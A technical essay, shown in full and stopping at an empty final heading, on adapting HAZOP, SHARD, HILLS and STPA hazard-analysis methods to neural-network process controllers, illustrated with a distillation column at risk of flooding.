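# Deviation lists for hazard reviews of neural network process controllers

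## Learned controllers in process plants and what counts as a deviation

A learned controller is software that runs part of an industrial process using a rule, called its policy, that no engineer wrote. The policy is a neural network, a long formula whose many adjustable numbers are set by fitting to plant data or by practice in a simulation. Before such a controller takes over the steam flow in a working plant, a review team normally meets to ask what could go wrong. The team usually produces a list of deviations, which are departures from what the designers intended, with the causes and consequences of each. Chemical companies have made such lists for pipes, pumps and vessels since the 1970s. For a learned controller, it is much less clear what belongs on the list, and even less clear what the deviations depart from.

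### A distillation column and its controls

One example is a distillation column that separates a mixture of two liquids. Steam boils the liquid at the base in a heat exchanger called the reboiler, and the vapour rises through a stack of perforated trays. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as the overhead product. The rest, called the reflux, flows back down over the trays and washes the heavier component out of the rising vapour. The heavier product leaves at the bottom.

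Control engineers sort the quantities in a process into groups. *Controller training based on historical data* (Cohen and Cohen, 2021), a patent assigned to the software company Imubit, defines these groups in the conventional way. Controlled variables are the ones the controller tries to steer, and manipulated variables are the ones it can set to do so. Disturbance variables also affect the process, but the controller cannot influence them. In the example column, the controller sets the reflux flow, the reboiler steam flow and the column pressure. It reads the impurity in the overhead product, the impurity in the bottoms product and the differential pressure (base pressure minus top pressure). The flow and composition of the feed are disturbances.

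Differential pressure matters because of flooding, which limits how hard anyone can run the column. Liquid drains from tray to tray only as long as the rising vapour does not hold it up. More steam means more vapour. More reflux means more liquid to drain. Lower pressure makes the vapour less dense, so that the same mass of it has to move faster. Past a certain point liquid collects on the trays faster than it can drain, the column starts to fill, and vapour carries liquid out of the top. The differential pressure climbs as this happens, since the vapour has to push through more and more liquid. In the example column it normally stands at 80 mbar, and the column floods at 96 mbar. (All numbers for this column are illustrative.)

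Flooding also reverses the effect of the controls. Increasing reflux and steam together makes both products purer below the flood point but less pure in a flooded column. A controller that adds steam when impurity rises is therefore correct only below 96 mbar.

Some real columns run this close to their limits. The trade magazine PTQ (2025) describes a debutaniser at the Big West refinery in Utah, which separates a light olefin stream from gasoline. The column was too small for its duty and ran near or beyond its flood point almost constantly. Operators each backed away from the limit differently, and after every flood they lost more time bringing the products back to specification. The refinery switched to a learned controller, and the magazine reports a 2% gain in throughput.

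One or two older layers usually sit between a controller of this kind and the valves. The lowest is the distributed control system (DCS), the network of industrial computers that reads the sensors, drives the valves and feeds the operators' screens. NIST's glossary entry *Control System* lists it among the standard types. The DCS runs hundreds of simple loops, each holding one measurement at a target value called its setpoint. Many plants also have advanced process control (APC) above the DCS. A common form of APC is model predictive control, which uses an explicit model of the process to calculate the series of moves with the best predicted result within stated limits, makes the first move, and then recalculates. McKinsey's article *AI* notes that APC needs constant upkeep as the process changes and that its use declines over time at many sites. The plant stores its past measurements, setpoints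 and valve positions in a database called the historian.

### From plant history to a policy that writes setpoints

Imubit's product is a useful case because a patent and the company's explanations are public. Imubit claims to have deployed more than 100 controllers in closed loop, meaning the software's outputs go to the plant without a person entering them. The patent describes many possible versions of the method, so its figures show what the inventors had in mind, not how any particular plant is configured.

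The work starts with measurements that the plant takes too seldom for control, since laboratories may analyse a product only a few times a day. According to PTQ, engineers use years of operating and laboratory data to build "inferentials", formulas that estimate such a slow measurement continuously from faster ones. The overhead impurity that a learned controller reads may well be such an estimate, and a review team can easily overlook this.

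The next component is the predictor, a neural network that stands in for the plant. For each moment in the historian data, it takes the recent values of the controlled, manipulated and disturbance variables and predicts the controlled variables one time step later. A training program compares each prediction with the plant's recorded values and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Cohen and Cohen calculate that one reading every fifteen seconds yields 5,760 time points a day and more than two million a year. In one version of the method, the engineers hold back part of the history, test the predictor on it, and accept the predictor if its average error falls below a threshold. Because that average covers years of mostly steady operation, it is a weak check on the predictor's accuracy during the few hours when the column was close to flooding.

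Neural networks are attractive here partly because they can represent reversals like the one at the flood point, which a single linear model with fixed gains cannot. Buenemann's *What the AFPM white paper says about adopting AI-based APC* gives an example from the catalytic cracker, the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into gasoline. One of the responses changes sign as the unit goes from cracking too little to cracking too much. Buenemann works in product marketing at Imubit, so her account is evidence of what the product is meant to do.

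The predictor then provides the simulations for training a second network, the policy. Training uses reinforcement learning, which improves the policy by trial and error to raise a numerical score, the reward. Each training episode has a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, either taken from the historian or invented. The policy sets the manipulated variables, the predictor calculates how the controlled variables respond, and the cycle repeats for perhaps a hundred steps. The training program then scores the whole episode and adjusts the policy. Buenemann, in *How a learned controller differs from real-time optimization*, describes millions of such simulations, with varying conditions, prices and constraints. Episode length matters to a reviewer because a hundred steps of fifteen seconds cover twenty-five minutes, and harm that takes longer to appear may never affect the score.

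Buenemann states that the trained policy writes setpoints to the existing APC or DCS every minute, within limits set by plant engineers, and that operators can take over at any time. The policy solves no optimisation problem while it runs. She presents this as an advantage, arguing that a real-time solver assumes its model is accurate and can give wrong results when the plant no longer matches the model. But the policy was also trained on a model. If the predictor is wrong about the column at 94 mbar, the error enters the policy during training and stays there, where no one can see it as a mismatch between a forecast and a reading. The patent partly addresses this problem. Its predictor can output a range of possible values instead of one, so that the policy trains under uncertainty, and the operators' display can show forecasts next to measurements. However, a range learned from historian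 data still provides little information about conditions missing from that data.

Imubit also says that the same inputs always produce the same move. This helps a review because a bad response found in simulation can be reproduced exactly, but it does not show that the move is right. The policy's inputs include a stretch of recent history, and the patent mentions input vectors of more than 200 values, in some versions more than 10,000, so exactly the same inputs will hardly ever occur twice on a real plant. Repeatability also does not guarantee similar moves at slightly different readings.

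The policy in this design stays fixed between updates, which the patent allows to come anywhere from every few hours to less than once a year. A controller that keeps learning on the live plant introduces further deviations. Not everything sold as AI is a learned controller. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Jonathan Alexander of the chemicals company Albemarle describes vendors under pressure to rename existing products as AI. A review team should therefore establish early whether a neural network chooses the outputs, because if it does not, much of what follows does not apply.

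### How a HAZOP team produces a deviation

The standard method for listing deviations is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which is covered in the International Electrotechnical Commission's guide *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). As the consultancy Primatech describes the procedure, a team of three to eight people, most of them from the plant, divides the process into parts, or nodes, typically a vessel or a length of pipe. For each node, the team establishes the design intent, which is the behaviour the designers require or want there, and expresses it through parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. The team then combines each parameter with a short list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For example, "more" applied to "pressure" gives the deviation "high pressure".

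In the example column, a team reviewing the steam line to the reboiler would identify the deviation "more steam flow" within minutes. A cause might be a control valve stuck open. The consequences are more vapour in the column, a rise in differential pressure from 80 towards 96 mbar, and flooding. Safeguards might include an alarm on high differential pressure and a trip that shuts off the steam. If these look too weak, the team records an action. The worksheet has a column for each of these items. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) lists the usual columns: guide word, element, deviation, possible causes, consequences, safeguards, comments and actions required.

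Process safety law requires a review of control changes because new control logic can lead to an accident that the last study did not consider. In the United States, OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, requires employers to address the effect on safety and health before they change the technology, equipment or procedures of a covered process.

A team can treat the controller itself as a node. Primatech names control loops as suitable nodes in a study of control systems. The node is then "the controller's steam output", the parameter is the steam setpoint, and the guide words apply to it as they would to a flow, though how well each one fits is a separate question. The team has difficulty before it applies the guide words, when it has to write down the design intent.

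### Design intent when there is only a reward

The design intent of an ordinary control loop can be stated in one sentence, such as "hold this temperature at its setpoint by moving this valve." Primatech warns, however, that design intent is hard to define even in conventional plants, that there is no universal standard for what it should contain, and that teams miss scenarios when they pick parameters from a checklist without thinking it through. A learned controller may have no such statement of intent, only the reward, constraints and training data its developers chose. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt a different hazard analysis method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They observe that the reward implicitly defines all of the system's objectives, including safety. Their test case is a delivery drone, but the observation applies equally to a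 column in a process plant.

The patent's own example of a reward shows what this means in practice. At each time step *k* the score is

$$-\beta_1 \max(P_k - P_{\text{bound}},\, 0)\; -\; \beta_2\, |Q_k - Q_{\text{goal}}|\; +\; \beta_3\, F_k \cdot \text{price}$$

where *P* is pressure, *Q* is product quality, *F* is product flow, and the three weights β, each between 0 and 1, express the user's priorities. The first term makes it costly to exceed the pressure bound. It does not forbid it. Every term trades against every other at a rate that the weights fix.

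Suppose the developers of the column's controller want the differential pressure to stay below 90 mbar and write a reward in this style. It deducts 1 point a minute for each millibar above 90, and 5 points a minute for each 0.1 percentage point of impurity above target. If the overhead product's impurity is 0.1 percentage point above target, extra reflux and steam would correct it but raise the differential pressure from 90 to 93 mbar. This would avoid a deduction of 5 points a minute and incur one of 3, so training will favour it, and the column will run at 93 mbar, halfway between the limit and the flood point. A shift engineer would call that a deviation, even though it is correct operation according to the reward.

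Constraints that developers impose separately from the reward can be looser than they appear. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) defines the control problem as minimising expected cost while keeping the plant inside its limits at every time step with at least a given probability. It adds that the usual framework for constrained reinforcement learning satisfies constraints only in expectation, and calls this insufficient for most engineering systems. For instance, if the example column spends 95% of its time at 80 mbar and 5% at 96 mbar, its average of 80.8 mbar is well within any sensible limit on the average, even though the column is flooded for more than an hour a day.

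The same survey notes that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself provide some properties engineers want from a control loop, including closed-loop stability and the ability to reach a setpoint without a lasting error. Process engineers seldom write these properties into a design intent, because for decades their methods came with ways to secure them. In a study of a learned controller, the design intent has to state them explicitly.

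Model predictive control has a similar problem, because it also minimises a weighted sum and engineers often let it exceed some limits for a penalty. But its model, limits and weights are available while it runs, so an engineer who wonders why the steam went up can check which limit was active and what the model predicted. In a learned controller, training has merged all of this into the network's parameters. The reward function is still on file, but it describes what the training aimed for, and the policy may have fallen short of that in ways that no file records.

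So what should the team measure deviations against? If they take the reward, they will catch a policy that learned its task badly and miss every fault in the task itself, as with the 93 mbar above. If they take past operation as the standard, the list fills up with the very changes the plant paid for, since a learned controller is meant to run the column differently from the operators. That leaves a statement of intent that the team writes itself, in terms of the plant and without reference to the network. For the example column it could begin like this:

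- Hold both impurities at or below their targets, with no more steam than that takes.
- Keep the differential pressure below 90 mbar. If it goes above, reduce steam or reflux until it is back, even if a product goes off specification.
- Make no move on the strength of a reading that the DCS has marked as bad.
- Keep the column in a condition that the basic loops can hold if an operator takes over.

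The second item always puts the flooding margin ahead of product quality, and a weighted sum with a finite exchange rate does not express that. Writing the statement therefore reveals a fault in the reward before anyone runs a simulation. Senczyszyn and colleagues follow a similar order with the drone. They first define losses, hazards and constraints, such as a separation of at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and only then examine what the trained policy does. But a team will never think of everything to include in a written intent, and whatever they leave out cannot show up as a deviation.

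### Output, cause and effect

Primatech reports that HAZOP practitioners often mistake causes or consequences for deviations. Asked what could go wrong when a fitter replaces a gasket, a novice says "leak", which is a consequence of the actual deviation, a gasket of the wrong specification. The mistake is easier to make with a learned controller because machine learning has its own names for failures. A list can easily end up with "distribution shift", "steam too high" and "column floods" as three separate entries when they are the cause, deviation and consequence in a single scenario.

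| First wording on the worksheet | What it describes | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Controller raises the steam setpoint with differential pressure at 92 mbar | A wrong output | Deviation |
| Predictor had almost no training data above 90 mbar | A fault inside the model | Cause |
| Column floods and overhead product goes off specification | An effect on the plant | Consequence |

The separation is useful because the same gap in the data can produce too much steam on one day and too little reflux on another, so a team that lists only the gap has not said what the plant should be protected from. Too much steam can come from a gap in the data, a badly weighted reward or a faulty inferential, and each needs a different repair. A wrong output may also have no effect, for example when a limit in the DCS caps the steam setpoint. The team will still want to know about the output, because the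 limit may not be there next time.

The nearest published scheme is in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022). It applies HAZOP at three levels: the whole system, the life cycle of the machine-learning component (data collection, labelling, deployment), and the inside of the network. The paper calls findings at the lower two levels latent hazards because nothing there acts on hardware directly, so they can cause harm only through the system level. In its example of an underwater vehicle that has to find its dock, an erratic trajectory is a system hazard, while low prediction accuracy from wrongly labelled images is a latent one. This separates the effect on the vehicle from the faults that cause it. The scheme separates the network's output from its internal faults less clearly, since it lists "wrong outputs" among the latent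 hazards inside the network. The paper also analyses only the vehicle's perception and leaves out its reinforcement-learning motion planner, the part most like a process controller. The three-way split in the table is an adaptation for plant use that Qi and colleagues do not propose.

Whether the split works in a meeting depends on how the team defines the node and what it means by a "wrong" output. If the node is the controller, an excessive steam setpoint is the deviation. If the node is the column, the deviation is "more vapour flow" and the excessive setpoint is listed as a cause. Both worksheets are correct, provided the team knows which one it is filling in. An output is wrong if it doesn't suit the actual state of the column, even when nothing inside the network has failed. Suppose a blocked pressure tapping makes the differential pressure read 80 mbar when it is really 94. The policy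 raises the steam, as it should at 80, and the column floods. That output belongs on the list, with the blocked tapping as its cause.

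## Guide words from HAZOP and control-system HAZOP applied to controller outputs

When a HAZOP team takes the controller's output as its node, guide words help it think of deviations that no member has seen. IEC defines seven basic guide words and gives four more as examples for clock time and sequence. A team may add its own if it chooses them before the examination starts.

IEC arranges the guide words and the parameters (which it calls properties) in a matrix, where each cell is a possible deviation. Many cells stay empty because the combination makes no sense, and the study leader usually selects the useful combinations in advance. The search is comprehensive only if the parameters cover every aspect of the design intent and the guide words cover every way of departing from it.

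HAZOP can be applied to more than pipes and vessels. IEC counts data and software as material, and allows a single control-system signal to be studied as a part. In the example column, the controller writes one such signal, the reflux setpoint, to the DCS every minute. The setpoint is normally near 50 tonnes an hour, which is an illustrative figure like the column's other numbers. Its design intent might read: "While the controller is in charge, write a reflux setpoint every minute that keeps the overhead product on specification without taking the differential pressure above 90 mbar."

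### Eleven words on one setpoint

The meanings in the table are IEC's. The readings for the reflux setpoint are worked out for this example.

| Guide word | Meaning | Reading for the reflux setpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Complete negation of the intent | The controller writes no new setpoint and the DCS keeps the old one | Usable |
| More | Quantitative increase | The setpoint is higher than the state of the column calls for | Trivial until the team names the state |
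| Less | Quantitative decrease | The setpoint is lower than the state of the column calls for | Trivial until the team names the state |
| As well as | Qualitative increase | The setpoint makes the right move and also swings up and down around it | Needs a new reading |
| Part of | Qualitative decrease | The reflux moves without the steam change that should accompany it | Needs a new reading |
| Reverse | Logical opposite of the intent | The setpoint rises when it should fall | Usable, if applied to the change |
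| Other than | Complete substitution | A number meant for another loop arrives as the reflux setpoint | Needs a new reading |
| Early | Relative to clock time | The reflux rises well before a heavier feed reaches the trays | Usable |
| Late | Relative to clock time | The reflux rises only when the product is already off specification | Usable |
| Before | Order or sequence | The reflux moves before the steam | Trivial in steady operation |
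| After | Order or sequence | The controller goes on writing after an operator has taken over | Usable |

"No" means much the same for a controller output as for flow in a pipe, but it can cover two different events. If the controller writes nothing, the reflux stays at 50 tonnes an hour, which does no harm until the feed changes. If it writes a zero, the trays lose their reflux and the overhead product soon goes off specification. The team should record the zero under "less", since it is an extreme case of that deviation.

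The guide word "more" is harder to apply to a controller output than to flow in a pipe. Any flow above a pipe's design flow counts as "more", but the reflux setpoint has no fixed correct value, because the controller's purpose is to change it. A setpoint of 56 tonnes an hour may be right for a difficult feed and dangerous when the differential pressure is already 92 mbar. "More reflux" therefore means little until the team adds the state of the column, which splits the single row into several, one for each state worth naming. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), another hazard analysis method, includes this context in every entry.

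"Reverse" originally suggests liquid flowing backwards. Applied to a setpoint, it can mean a change with the wrong sign, and this may be the most valuable row in the table for this distillation column. When the column is flooded, at 97 mbar, a policy that responds as it would at 80 mbar will increase reflux as impurity rises, which makes the product worse.

"As well as", "part of" and "other than" are easy to apply to a mixture, which can contain an extra component, lack one, or be a different liquid. A team applying them to a single number has to decide what they mean, and two teams could decide differently. "Other than" might describe a software update that changes the order of the policy's outputs, so that the DCS reads one setpoint as another. "Before" is of little use because the policy calculates all three setpoints together, so there is no order to get wrong within one minute. It would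 be more useful during a start-up.

### How the words changed for computers

Doubts about whether plant guide words fit computers are much older than learned controllers. In the late 1980s the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), began to log incidents involving computer-controlled plant. Jones's *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant* attributes about half of the first fifty or so to software problems, including programs written by people who had not understood the process dynamics. About a third involved misunderstandings between operators and the computer, and about a third involved maintenance, with some overlap between the groups. Only a tenth came from faulty computer hardware, so a study that looked only for broken components would have missed most of these incidents.

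A little later, Jones pointed out in *Computers in Chemical Plant* that an engineer could, at least in theory, follow the steps of most programs then in use. Newer systems relied on value judgements and weighted preferences, and Jones was uneasy about the "neural computers" that suppliers were promising next.

In 1991 HSE published Peter Andow's guidance on HAZOP procedures for computer-controlled plants, which Qi and colleagues cite as the source of CHAZOP, a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems. Pumfrey (1999) writes in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* that the chemicals company ICI also used the name "CHAZOP" for a checklist compiled from its own database of incidents and accidents. From 1988 ICI applied the checklist to every new programmable controller on its sites. The questions covered topics such as power supply and control of the code, and Pumfrey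 considers them too general for analysing how a computer might behave. A plant manager who hears that a controller has "had a CHAZOP" should therefore ask whether this means a HAZOP-style study or a checklist like ICI's.

Burns and Pitblado proposed a fuller scheme in 1993, with three linked studies. The first is a conventional HAZOP of the plant. The second covers the programmable system, applying "no", "more", "less" and "wrong" to its signals and actions, and the third covers the people who run it. For this human study, Broomfield (1997), in *The Integration of Hazard Evaluation Procedures and Requirements Engineering*, lists "no", "more" and "less" with information, and "no" and "wrong" with action. Broomfield and Pumfrey mention no trial of the method in their summaries, though Broomfield notes that Burns and Pitblado drew on several incidents in which human error played a significant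 part. Pumfrey complains that the 1993 paper doesn't make clear whether the signals are inside the computer or pass into and out of it.

The human study is still useful for a learned controller. Applying "less information" to the example column gives "the operator sees the reflux setpoint rise but not the reading that prompted it", which none of the eleven rows above would have produced. An operator who cannot tell why the reflux is rising may take over too late or unnecessarily.

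Other proposals from the same years gave each kind of element in a software diagram its own guide words. Broomfield reports one by Chudleigh and a co-author in which a data flow could be "corrupted", absent, or connected to the wrong source or destination, while a process could fail, make an error, stop partway, or be the wrong process. These words are closer to a list of known software faults than to open prompts. They help a team that knows the software's structure, but a policy network has little structure of that kind.

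### SHARD and its six failure classes

In his own method, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), Pumfrey replaced the process-plant guide words with a set of failure classes from research into how computer systems fail. He added "commission", for an output that appears when there should be none. Process engineers had refined the plant words over some thirty years, and Pumfrey saw no assurance that they would work as well for software. SHARD treats each transmission of a value from one component to another as a service that can fail in its provision, timing or value.

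| Group | Failure class | Example for the reflux setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Omission | No setpoint reaches the DCS this minute |
| Provision | Commission | A setpoint arrives although an operator has switched the controller off |
| Timing | Early | A setpoint arrives before the reflux loop is ready to accept it |
| Timing | Late | A setpoint arrives three minutes after the readings behind it |
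| Value | Coarse (detectably wrong) | 500 tonnes an hour, far beyond the range of the flow meter |
| Value | Subtle (undetectably wrong) | 56 tonnes an hour when the column needs 50 |

The guide word "commission" clearly helps because it points reviewers directly to unwanted controller output after an operator takes over. Reviewers using the guide word "after" would find this case only if someone thought of handover.

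Four main case studies shaped SHARD, none of them on a process plant. The earliest covered a gun control system that British Aerospace was fitting into a new class of frigate. The company could not spare its staff to finish the study, but a small group recorded some seventy entries, many of them questions about how the old system worked. In a later study of computer-assisted braking, two researchers spent about 300 hours on 73 deviations in nine data flows. In another, engineers examined an interlock that stops two missile launchers on a ship from firing at the same time. At their first meeting, they quickly picked out the parts of the design that the company had already marked as doubtful in its own analyses.

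The most instructive trial was on an aircraft subsystem for tests and maintenance data. Pumfrey had prepared a refined table of guide words, with separate entries for each type of data and each way of transmitting it. The five team members argued over the entries, revised them as they went, and had to go back over finished pages after each revision. They completed only seven data flows in two days, but they confirmed a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis had missed. Afterwards they said they would rather have used only the six basic classes, which they also thought were more relevant to software than the traditional HAZOP words. Pumfrey concluded that guide words are mostly useful for starting discussion, and dropped the refined table.

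Pumfrey led the aircraft study and took part in the others, and some participants already knew their systems well, so the trials offer experience of using SHARD but do not measure how much it finds. In the braking study, the researchers found it much quicker to start with the outputs and work back, because a computer can cause harm only through its outputs. If an output has no hazardous failure, whatever feeds only that output needs little study. The same approach works for a plant, so a review of the example column would start with the three setpoints rather than the policy's inputs, which may number more than 200.

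SHARD's handling of wrong values suits a learned controller less well. A working policy network writes a number every minute, on time and within range, so most of the six classes cover faults in the software around the network, and nearly all of the network's own possible errors fall under "subtle". The braking study exposed another problem with that class. Missing or late values can also go undetected, so Pumfrey moved detection into a separate column of the worksheet. That leaves a single class for wrong values, which gives a team no more help than the guide words "more" and "less".

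### HILLS, from the vehicle down to the network

HILLS, a three-level method by Qi and colleagues, is the only one of these HAZOP variants designed for machine learning. They list eleven example nodes for their underwater vehicle.

| Level | Nodes | One entry from the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| System | User; hardware components; data transmission | "No action" in data transmission leads to an erratic trajectory |
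| Machine-learning lifecycle | Data collection; labelling; data preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; model deployment; localisation | "Wrong label" leads to low prediction accuracy |
| Inside the model | Feature extracting; object detection | "Wrong extracting" leads to wrong outputs |

Hyperparameters are settings the developers choose before training, such as the number of layers. The lifecycle level includes localisation (working out where the vehicle is), even though this happens during the mission. Inside the model, the analysts treat each layer as a node if the network has no more than five layers. In a larger network, like the one on the vehicle, they group layers into blocks by function. They can skip this lowest level if they have already found every hazard, and a way to deal with it, at the higher levels.

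Some of the old words take on new meanings in the lifecycle level. "Less" and "more" refer to the amount of data, and "part of" to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Qi and colleagues then add five words for the lifecycle and the model:

- "Wrong" means a wrong setting or data value.
- "Invalid" means an invalid value or flow of data, possibly in conflict with another component.
- "Incomplete" means an incomplete data value.
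- "Perturbed" means that an outside attacker has altered the data.
- "Incapable" means that nobody can label part of the data.

The guide words also connect the levels. When the same word appears at two levels, as in "no action" and "no localisation", the analysts ask whether one deviation causes the other. Qi and colleagues concede that choosing guide words is subjective and that experts may use different words for the same cause, which would hide the connection. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes and effects by probabilities, but its probabilities are only illustrative.

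The paper demonstrates HILLS on the vehicle but has no comparison study using only the old guide words. It shows that analysts can fill in the worksheets, but not whether the five additions help a competent team find anything it would otherwise miss.

### The new words on the column

"Wrong reflux setpoint" fairly describes nearly every usable row in the table of eleven, so it gives a team no particular direction in which to look. Burns and Pitblado already used the guide word "wrong" in 1993. It works better on narrow nodes, since a wrong label or a wrong scaling factor on the differential pressure signal is fairly definite. "Wrong" contributes less as the node gets broader, and a controller output is about as broad as a node can be.

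"Invalid" is more useful because it prompts reviewers to look for conflicts with other components. Suppose the policy outputs a reflux setpoint of 64 tonnes an hour, but a limit in the DCS holds the setpoint at 60. If the policy takes its own earlier output as an input, instead of the setpoint the DCS actually used, its next move will start from a reflux flow that does not exist. None of the eleven original words leads reviewers to this problem as quickly.

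"Incomplete" identifies a missing input, such as an analyser reading that the software replaces with the last good value, though "part of" would also identify it. "Perturbed" covers deliberate tampering, which the process industry's guide words omit. "Incapable" hardly applies, because the column's controller learns from measurements rather than human-labelled images. The nearest equivalent is a period in the historical data without laboratory results, which leaves the engineers nothing to fit an inferential model to.

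Most of these findings belong in the causes column of the worksheet, and so do those from the HILLS lifecycle nodes. Applying "part of" to data preprocessing might lead the team to consider that an engineer removed the flooded hours from the training data as outliers. That would be an excellent entry, but the team would still not know what the controller will do to the reflux.

HILLS, the vehicle study, leaves out the motion planner, so it has no nodes for the reward, the training simulator, or the training episodes. A plant team reviewing a process controller would also have to add these. The existing guide words work well enough on them. "Part of" applied to the reward suggests a missing penalty for flooding, and "less" applied to the episodes suggests runs too short for slow damage to affect the score.

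A short search in October 2026 found no guide-word proposal from 2025 or 2026 for learned controllers in process plants. Most recent work on HAZOP and AI is about using AI to help carry out the study. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026) is a literature review on how such tools could help HAZOP keep up with a plant's changing risks. Webinar slides on generative AI in hazard studies from the industry body EPSC exclude machine learning in process control from their scope.

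### New guide words or better parameters

Some engineers would keep the existing guide words and change the parameters in IEC's matrix instead. They argue that the words are general enough, and that a team that finds nothing has applied them to poor parameters. For example, applying "more" to "reflux setpoint" yields little, while applying it to "time at the limit" yields a good deal.

Broomfield makes the best case for deciding what to examine before choosing guide words. HAZOP descends from method study, a technique for improving how people work, in which the analyst selects the work, records how it is done, and then examines it. Guide words belong to the examination step. Broomfield thinks software versions of HAZOP run into trouble because their designers keep refining the guide words and neglect what to select and how to record it. According to Pumfrey, Fencott and Hebbron had already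 taken a similar approach. They followed each of the software's responses to an event, chose property words that described the response's purpose, and only then attached guide words.

The SHARD trials support this view only in part. The aircraft team found that more precise guide words slowed it down, but it preferred a new set of general words to the old ones. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* notes that no systematic method exists for adapting guide words to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever adapts them. It adds that too many guide words can weaken a study as much as too few. IEC admits that the choice of properties is also partly subjective.

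Two deviations on the example column show where each approach helps. In one, the controller holds the differential pressure at 89 mbar for eight hours, just inside its limit, because that is the cheapest way to meet the purity target. Each minute's reflux setpoint is defensible given the readings. Applying "more", "less", "reverse", "wrong" or "invalid" to the setpoints does not reveal the deviation. It is particularly hard to find with SHARD, which treats every transmission as a separate event, because none of the 480 setpoints written in those eight hours is a failure. If the team adds "time within 2 mbar of the limit" as a parameter, applying "more" to it reveals the deviation immediately. The team then has to decide how long is too long, because the written intent for the column does not specify a time limit.

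In the other case, the DCS marks the overhead impurity estimate as bad, and the controller keeps raising reflux in response to it. A team that applies "invalid" to the impurity estimate finds this deviation almost immediately. The old guide words take longer, because "no impurity estimate" suggests a missing number, and here the number is present and looks normal. A team that had listed "status of the reading" as a parameter could apply "other than" to get "status other than good" and reach the same finding. The better parameter therefore works in both cases, while the new guide word works only in this one.

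That comparison favours the parameters, but it overstates their value. "More time at the limit" identifies a deviation because somebody had already thought of time at the limit. Guide words are supposed to help a team find deviations nobody has thought of, and a parameter invented after a deviation is known is little evidence that the method will find the next one. The approach is convincing only if the team can choose its parameters before it knows what they will uncover.

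This is feasible for a controller output because the ways to describe a signal are fairly general. One possible set has six members: the value, the direction of its last change, the size of that change, the time it has kept the plant near a limit, its agreement with the other outputs, and the status of the readings behind it. With eleven guide words and three outputs, that makes 198 cells. Broomfield warns that HAZOP can produce an unmanageable number of combinations when a team examines process deviations together with computer states, and 198 cells would take a full week to review. But many cells are empty or repeat one another, and a study leader can strike them out beforehand, as IEC advises. Adding "invalid" would create 18 more cells, which seems worthwhile given the bad impurity estimate. Adding "wrong" would also create 18, but they would all repeat cells already in the matrix.

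## Unsafe control actions from STPA as a source of deviations

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) requires every entry to name the state of the plant, which a team using guide words must remember to add. Nancy Leveson developed the method at MIT from the view that accidents are failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. One example is a policy network that writes a harmful setpoint on time and within range.

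Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, describe four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss when conditions around it are at their worst.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of what controls what, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up.
3. They look for unsafe control actions, meaning actions or omissions by a controller that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
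4. They look for loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why the plant might not carry out a safe action.

For the example column, the losses are injury, damaged equipment and unsellable product. The written design intent gives two hazards, column flooding and off-specification product. Leveson and Thomas let hazards cover lost performance as well as danger to people. In the control structure, the operator supervises the learned controller, which writes setpoints to the DCS, and the DCS moves the valves. The operator is also a controller, so the same analysis covers an operator switching the software off too late.

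The third step of STPA supplies the deviations. Teaching slides from IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, give the example of a chemical reactor whose computer closes the water valve while the catalyst valve is open. *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods*, a case study at an Algerian steel plant, applies STPA to controlling the level of liquid steel in a casting mould, where the controllers are conventional.

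### The four categories on the steam setpoint

Leveson and Thomas sort unsafe control actions into four categories. The table applies them to the column's steam setpoint, which is normally near 10 tonnes an hour. Its entries and numbers are illustrative. The table lists raising and lowering the setpoint as separate actions, because a controller that writes a number every minute would otherwise always be "providing" a control action.

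| Category | Unsafe control action, with its context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing | The controller does not lower the steam setpoint while the differential pressure is above 90 mbar and rising | Flooding |
| Providing | The controller raises the steam setpoint while the column is flooded | Flooding continues, products off specification |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller lowers the steam setpoint more than three minutes after the differential pressure passes 90 mbar | Flooding |
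| Stopped too soon | The controller stops lowering the steam setpoint when the differential pressure first dips below 90 mbar, with excess liquid still on the trays | Flooding |
| Applied too long | The controller goes on lowering the steam setpoint after the column has drained | Bottoms product off specification |

A guide-word team is most likely to miss the "not providing" entry, because "no", applied to a signal, suggests that the signal is absent. Here the controller writes 10 tonnes an hour every minute, on time and within range, while the differential pressure climbs from 90 to 95 mbar. The team notices the missing reduction only by asking what the controller should do in this state.

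"Applied too long" also suggests the eight hours at 89 mbar, which the team found with the guide words only after adding a parameter for time near the limit. The column does not flood at 89 mbar, but STPA assumes a worst-case environment, in which a sudden rise in feed would push the column over the limit.

Leveson and Thomas insist that the context describe the true state of the plant, not the controller's estimate of it. For the blocked pressure tapping, the entry is therefore "raises the steam while the differential pressure is 94 mbar", not "while it reads 80 mbar". The blockage itself enters the analysis only in the fourth step. An entry also stays on the list when a safeguard already exists, such as a limit in the DCS, because in the worst case the safeguard fails.

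Leveson and Thomas say the four categories are provably complete. The reasoning is plausible, since a controller either provides an action or does not, and an action it rightly provides can still have the wrong timing or duration. But a complete set of categories does not ensure that the team has found every dangerous context. The categories have also changed. Early applications of STPA did not include "applied too long", which was added in 2011 after a more systematic procedure revealed unsafe actions that analysts had overlooked.

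### Context tables

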